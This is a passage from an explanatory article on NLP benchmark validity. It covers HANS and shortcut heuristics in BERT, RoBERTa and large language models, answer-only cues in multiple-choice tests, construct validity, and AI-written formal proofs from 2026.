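If the models learned these rules from MNLI, better training data should remove them. The researchers generated 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and retrained all four models on the combined data. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on the non-entailed pairs for all three heuristics, and SPINN scored at least 90%. BERT's MNLI score did not drop. DA reached only 26% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as expected for a model that doesn't represent word order.

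The models might simply have memorised the templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those. For BERT, the results varied widely:

| Template left out of the added training | Correct label | BERT, MNLI only | BERT, with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
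| Relative clause on the subject | Not entailed | 1% | 93% |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| Passive, roles reversed | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive, roles kept | Entailed | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after a word like "because" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |

The added data contained no swaps, but BERT still got every swap right, so it had learned something beyond the templates. On passives, it seems to have learned a new wrong rule. When the only passives in the added data were not entailed, BERT rejected the entailed ones too, although it had got those right before.

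The researchers also tested with sentence pairs that make comparisons, written by another team. In one pair, "the cat" and "the dog" swap places around "is not more nasty than". The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The retraining results suggest that BERT's failures came more from its training data than its architecture. The same network went from near zero to 100% accuracy when the training examples changed. Other work had found that pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it could probably already tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that knowledge. Architecture still had some influence, since SPINN did better than ESIM on the constituent and subsequence cases after training on the same data.

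### One hundred copies of BERT

The 0% on swaps came from a single trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On subject-object swaps, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. On another template, where a phrase like "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, they ranged from 4% to 76%. An MNLI score therefore gives almost no indication of how a particular copy of BERT will handle word order.

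Accuracy varied between runs mainly on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, where it ranged from 5% to 55%. No run exceeded 14% on the subsequence cases or 24% on the constituent cases. So the original study's 0% on swaps came from an unusually poor run, but its main finding holds across runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar results from three new runs of ordinary BERT training: 9.5% on non-entailed lexical overlap, 1.4% on subsequence and 5.3% on constituent.

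McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) offers some support. It describes blending the weights of pairs of runs, using the five best and the five worst on non-entailed lexical overlap. Blends of two heuristic-following runs worked well, but blends of a heuristic-following run with a better one tended to work badly. The runs seem to have settled on different strategies rather than stronger or weaker forms of the same one.

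### RoBERTa and longer training

RoBERTa was much better than BERT at HANS as well as at GLUE. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reported averages of 62.5% for BERT-base, 71.4% for BERT-large and 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reported 80% to 82% for RoBERTa-large, depending on the training software. The paper's own software also raised BERT-base from 54% to 69% without changing the model's design. The smallest versions of BERT stayed at chance.

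A model that averages 82% must score at least 64% on the non-entailed pairs, since the entailed half contributes at most 50 points. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports separate figures for the lexical overlap part of HANS, after one pass through MNLI and after six.

| Model | Entailed, one pass | Not entailed, one pass | Entailed, six passes | Not entailed, six passes |
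|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 | 3.6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 | 9.7 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 | 81.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

BERT-base gained 40 points on non-entailed pairs but lost 35 on entailed ones, so most of its apparent improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. RoBERTa-large did learn to tell the two apart. Its MNLI accuracy rose by only 1.5 points between the first and sixth training passes, so a developer watching that score would have had little reason to continue training.

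Tu and colleagues traced such gains to the few counterexamples in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Pretraining let the models learn from rare counterexamples that a BERT network without pretraining could not use, but pretraining alone had not taught them to avoid the heuristic.

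The improvement did not extend to QQP, the task of matching Quora questions. A challenge set called PAWS contains question pairs with nearly the same words, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. After six training passes through QQP, RoBERTa-large was 91.9% accurate on ordinary QQP pairs, according to Bandel and colleagues. On PAWS it recognised 94.8% of the true paraphrases but only 23.9% of the pairs that differed in meaning. HANS may be easier to learn because its sentences are short and come from a few templates. Tu and colleagues found that models trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100%, while models trained on PAWS struggled to reach 90%.

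### Large language models

Large language models can attempt HANS by answering a written prompt, without training on MNLI. Early results were poor. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, scored 51.6% with no worked examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported results separately by label. In the table, the figure for entailed pairs is the mean over the three heuristics.

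| Model | Examples in prompt | Entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 96.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | None | 82.6 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 53.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 68.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three | 99.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with rearranged words but still labeled about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequences as entailed. Mistral-7B nearly matched it on the non-entailed pairs, but only because it often answered "not entailed" regardless of the sentences. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on constituents to 94% but lowered its score on subsequences to 61.3%.

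With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B behaved almost exactly like the BERT of 2019. Those examples came from MNLI, which may have encouraged the same behaviour, though three examples are very few and GPT-4 was hardly affected. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that examples helped Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a great deal on HANS, and that larger models did better. They also searched the training data of two models they had built and found almost no text from HANS, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain those models' scores.

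By 2025, the gap between HANS and ordinary NLI data had become small for the best models tested. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without examples in the prompt. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports that, with eight SNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 88.1% on HANS and 91.0% on SNLI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.9% and 89.8%. Both papers give only averages, so most of the remaining errors could still be wrong predictions of entailment.

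No HANS results appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. Developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues looked through the major releases up to late 2024 and found NLI scores reported for only one, GPT-3.

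## What a benchmark score can show about understanding

Models that rely on cue words such as "not", or on rules such as counting shared words, score well while the test resembles the training data but fail once the examples change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treated this as a general problem of machine learning. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't carry over to more challenging conditions.

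Their simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these images correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. The usual test images follow the same layout, so any of these rules would give a perfect score, and the score can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to new positions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the network had learned position.

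In the usual kind of test, which researchers call "independent and identically distributed", the examples come from the same source as the training examples. An "out-of-distribution" test changes the conditions. A model that has learned the rule the designers intended passes both kinds of test, but one that relies on a shortcut passes only the first. HANS is an out-of-distribution test for models trained on MNLI.

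What such a test can show depends largely on which conditions the tester thinks to change. RoBERTa-large could do well on HANS's word-overlap cases and still fail on PAWS, so passing one test rules out only one suspected shortcut on one task.

Geirhos and colleagues also described rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Psychologists have a rule for such cases, called Morgan's Canon, against crediting an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one explains its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues proposed the same rule for neural networks, with shortcuts as the lower process. The rule doesn't establish that an ability is absent, and they added that networks can acquire high-level abilities.

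### Two senses of "understanding"

In one sense, understanding English means using it correctly across many situations. Someone who understands "The doctor was paid by the actor" can say who paid whom, and can still do so when the nouns, the topic or the form of the question changes. Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, and experiments can measure it.

In another sense, understanding requires a link between words and the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, because its training data contains only the form of language and not the things the language is about.

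Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, accepted this argument for some definitions of "meaning" but thought people concluded too much from it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone, consult it for every sentence, and still have no access to meaning in this sense. The argument also doesn't support strong predictions about models that are trained on something besides text, such as images, or fine-tuned to output labels, as GLUE's systems were.

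The experiments on artifacts and heuristics therefore test only whether models use language robustly. A text-only model that scored 100% on HANS would still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, and BERT's failures on HANS are not evidence for their view. Bowman found papers that cited Bender and Koller as if their work had shown that fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting biased patterns, a different claim that needs experimental evidence.

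### The sceptical argument

The case against the GLUE score, in the sense of robust use, can be set out in four steps:

1. A score shows understanding only if shortcuts could not have earned it.
2. Shortcuts could have earned much of the GLUE score.
3. The winning systems used those shortcuts.
4. So the score did not show understanding.

The opening premise is too strict. Almost any exam can be passed by some route its writers didn't intend, if only by luck, and exams are still informative. A better version compares how likely the score is with understanding and without it. If *U* means that a system understands and *S* is its score, then

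P(*U* | *S*) / P(not *U* | *S*) = [P(*S* | *U*) / P(*S* | not *U*)] × [P(*U*) / P(not *U*)]

To judge what a benchmark score shows about understanding, we need to know how high a system could score using shortcuts alone. If shortcuts would produce the same score as easily as understanding would, the score is little evidence of understanding. If shortcuts alone would score 60% and a system scores 90%, the result is good evidence that the system is using something beyond those shortcuts.

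The same test score can show different things about a person and a machine. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that machines might master the entrance exams for law and medical schools without being qualified as lawyers or doctors. An admissions office can assume that a human candidate with a high score also has many ordinary abilities the exam never tests, but nobody can assume that about a program.

The best direct evidence of how much shortcuts helped on GLUE comes from MNLI, one of its nine tasks. RoBERTa scored about 60% on MNLI when given only the hypothesis. That is a minimum for what shortcuts can achieve, because it leaves out those that need both sentences. There is also some evidence for QQP, but the striking results on SNLI and ARCT are on tasks GLUE does not score.

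Flaws in MNLI also don't easily explain how machines passed people, because the crowdworkers beat RoBERTa on that task. The flaws could still have mattered, since a loss of 13 points on MNLI would have erased RoBERTa's lead in the average. Shortcuts may have added that many points to RoBERTa's score, but none of the experiments on RoBERTa measured this. In the ranking trick on QNLI and the reformatted pronoun puzzles, engineers changed the question the model had to answer, which is a weakness in the benchmark but not a shortcut that a network learned.

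The evidence that the winning systems used shortcuts is indirect, because the original studies tested older systems or single BERT models, not the stronger ensembles at the top of the leaderboard. Single RoBERTa models later showed milder versions of the same faults. It is reasonable to conclude that the winners sometimes used shortcuts, but not that they used only shortcuts.

Even with these corrections, the GLUE average did not by itself show a robust understanding of English. The much stronger claim that the systems understood nothing also requires that a system which uses shortcuts has no other ability. But a student who passes an exam whose answers had leaked may still know the material. The experiments also count against that premise, since DIIN got most of the Hard items right and RoBERTa usually answered correctly when Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context.

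### Linzen's case against the usual test

Tal Linzen, one of the makers of HANS, thought the problem lay in how the field measured progress as well as in particular datasets. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) criticised the routine of pretraining a network on any amount of text, fine-tuning it on a task, and testing it on examples from the same source. If workers tend to write "not" in contradictions, a random split puts that habit in both the training set and the test set. A model that learns this habit scores higher, but the score doesn't show that the model relied on it.

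Linzen also objected that leaderboards ignore how much text a model needs. He estimated that BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words, RoBERTa on 28 billion and Google's T5 on 130 billion, while a person hears or reads fewer than 100 million before adulthood. This objection is strong if the aim is to imitate how people learn, but weaker against a claim of understanding, because a system that learned inefficiently might still use language well.

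Linzen also thought comparisons with human annotators were arguably unfair, because the models had practised on far more examples. He suggested giving people the same amount of exposure, which he called an "entertaining though somewhat cruel experiment". Whether a system is better than humans at a task therefore depends on which humans it is compared with and how much practice they had.

He wanted to keep the existing leaderboards and add one with a standard, moderate amount of pretraining text, test sets that experts write to represent correct use of language, and no fine-tuning on the benchmark itself. He also wanted results broken down by linguistic phenomenon. GLUE offered such a breakdown in its diagnostic set, but the overall average score got most of the attention.

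### Bowman's two warnings

In 2019 Bowman told Quanta Magazine that GLUE had no single "cheap trick" but had "lots of shortcuts" that would help a model. He thought BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but did not understand English "in a comprehensive and robust way". The later experiments fit this view well.

By 2021 he was more worried about the opposite error, which he called "underclaiming", or making current systems sound less capable than they are. One common form is to cite an old model's failure as a limit of new ones. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool reading-comprehension systems. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on the harder of their two tests. By 2019 BERT scored 64 on that test and XLNet 69, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest models.

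Bowman used Linzen's paper as an example because it cited Jia and Liang to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". The criticism is partly fair, but Linzen also cited the HANS study for that statement, which tested the much more recent BERT. Still, RoBERTa was already available when Linzen wrote, and it turned out to do much better than BERT on HANS.

Such delays were common. Bowman sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Anyone who read that literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

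Bowman also distrusted absolute scores on test sets that researchers build from a model's own mistakes. That model scores zero on such a set by design, however good it is. Because careful people disagree about some labels, someone could in principle build a set on which a careful person would score zero too. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had recommended a related method in Quanta Magazine, in which an algorithm removes examples containing clues that give away the answer. She reported that BERT's scores could drop significantly after this filtering, while people's did not drop as much. Comparing the model with people helps, but Bowman's objection still partly applies because filtering can change a test's difficulty by an arbitrary amount.

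His remedy was that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. By that standard, a fair summary of the original HANS result would be that BERT, which RoBERTa soon overtook, failed on sentences that researchers had written to defeat word-matching rules.

Bowman argued that if a company can see that its system works, it will stop listening to researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, including when they warn about real harms such as bias. He had helped create GLUE and so had some stake in its reputation, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

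### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests have since become a standard way to evaluate language models, and researchers have repeated the 2018 experiments on them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Score from the options alone |
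|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 87% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to fix benchmarks have sometimes made them worse. GoldenSwag is a selection of better items from HellaSwag, but the small model scored 93% on it from the answer options alone. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and these may be easier to tell from the right ones.

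Chandak and colleagues trained their model on these cues, however. When they only prompted the same network, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options instead of 41%. Developers can test large language models by prompting alone, so the models have less chance than GLUE entries had to learn a benchmark's quirks. Chandak and colleagues accepted that a model which sees the question need not use the cues, but they still preferred to remove the options, have the model write its own answer, and use a second model to compare that answer with the correct one.

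A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question hasn't always used a shallow trick. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options and read a sample of the reasoning that some of them wrote. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The engine was the right answer, but the question was about exothermic reactions. This reasoning no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

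More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question from its possible answers takes knowledge, often the same knowledge the question tests. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

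*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea in a larger audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options without also working out the question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models tested. The counts depend on language models as judges, and the best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut decisions. Still, the result supports Srikanth and Rudinger's point about NLI that success on part of the input doesn't show how a model uses the whole. Rachel Rudinger worked on all three studies, so a test by another group would be useful.

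### Flaws that lower scores

Badly written questions were a more serious problem in the *BenchMarker* audit. Models averaged about 75% on items that broke two or more rules of good question writing and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero" and the option "does not change" is marked wrong.

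Errors like this hide ability. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to physics benchmarks, and separated the models' real mistakes from faults in the questions and grading. They found that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning the models had little left to gain on them. The original scores had understated the models' ability. A flaw in a benchmark is therefore not in itself a reason to think a model is worse than its score.

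A more basic problem is that the makers of many benchmarks haven't settled what they measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to its construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the test measured that ability, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Similar questions would apply to GLUE, since "language understanding" is a contested term and a gap of half a point settled who was ahead.

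Claims of "superhuman" ability have the same problems. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems counts as having mathematical ability. Only about a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

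### Proofs that no answer key could supply

The doubts about GLUE do not apply to some achievements. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products of entries, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. Many terms therefore cancel, which makes the determinant easy to compute. The conjecture was that no comparably short calculation exists for the permanent.

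The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained what the proofs establish. For an *n* × *n* table, Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. A polynomial number of steps, *n*^*k*, equals exp(*k* · log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. So no polynomial number is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

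Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that a mathematician used Anthropic's models that same month to obtain a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Annotation artifacts can't explain results like these. No crowdworker had written a labelled answer, there was no short list of options to choose from, and a proof that only resembled a good one would have failed the check. In the odds formula, the probability that shortcuts like those found in MNLI would produce this evidence is close to zero. The evidence refutes any general claim that AI systems succeed only by exploiting cues in test data.

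A formal proof is less informative about everyday language. It shows the best a system can do, perhaps after many failed attempts, while a benchmark average measures how often the system is right. Lean can also check each attempt exactly, but no program can do the same for whether a reader has caught the tone of an email or understood an ambiguous request. A system that can prove VP ≠ VNP may well be very good at those things, but the evidence has to come from tests of ordinary language under changed conditions. The proofs also don't affect Bender and Koller's argument, since a formal proof doesn't require a link between words and physical things. And the successes of 2026 can't show what BERT understood in 2019, by the same reasoning that Bowman applied to old failures.
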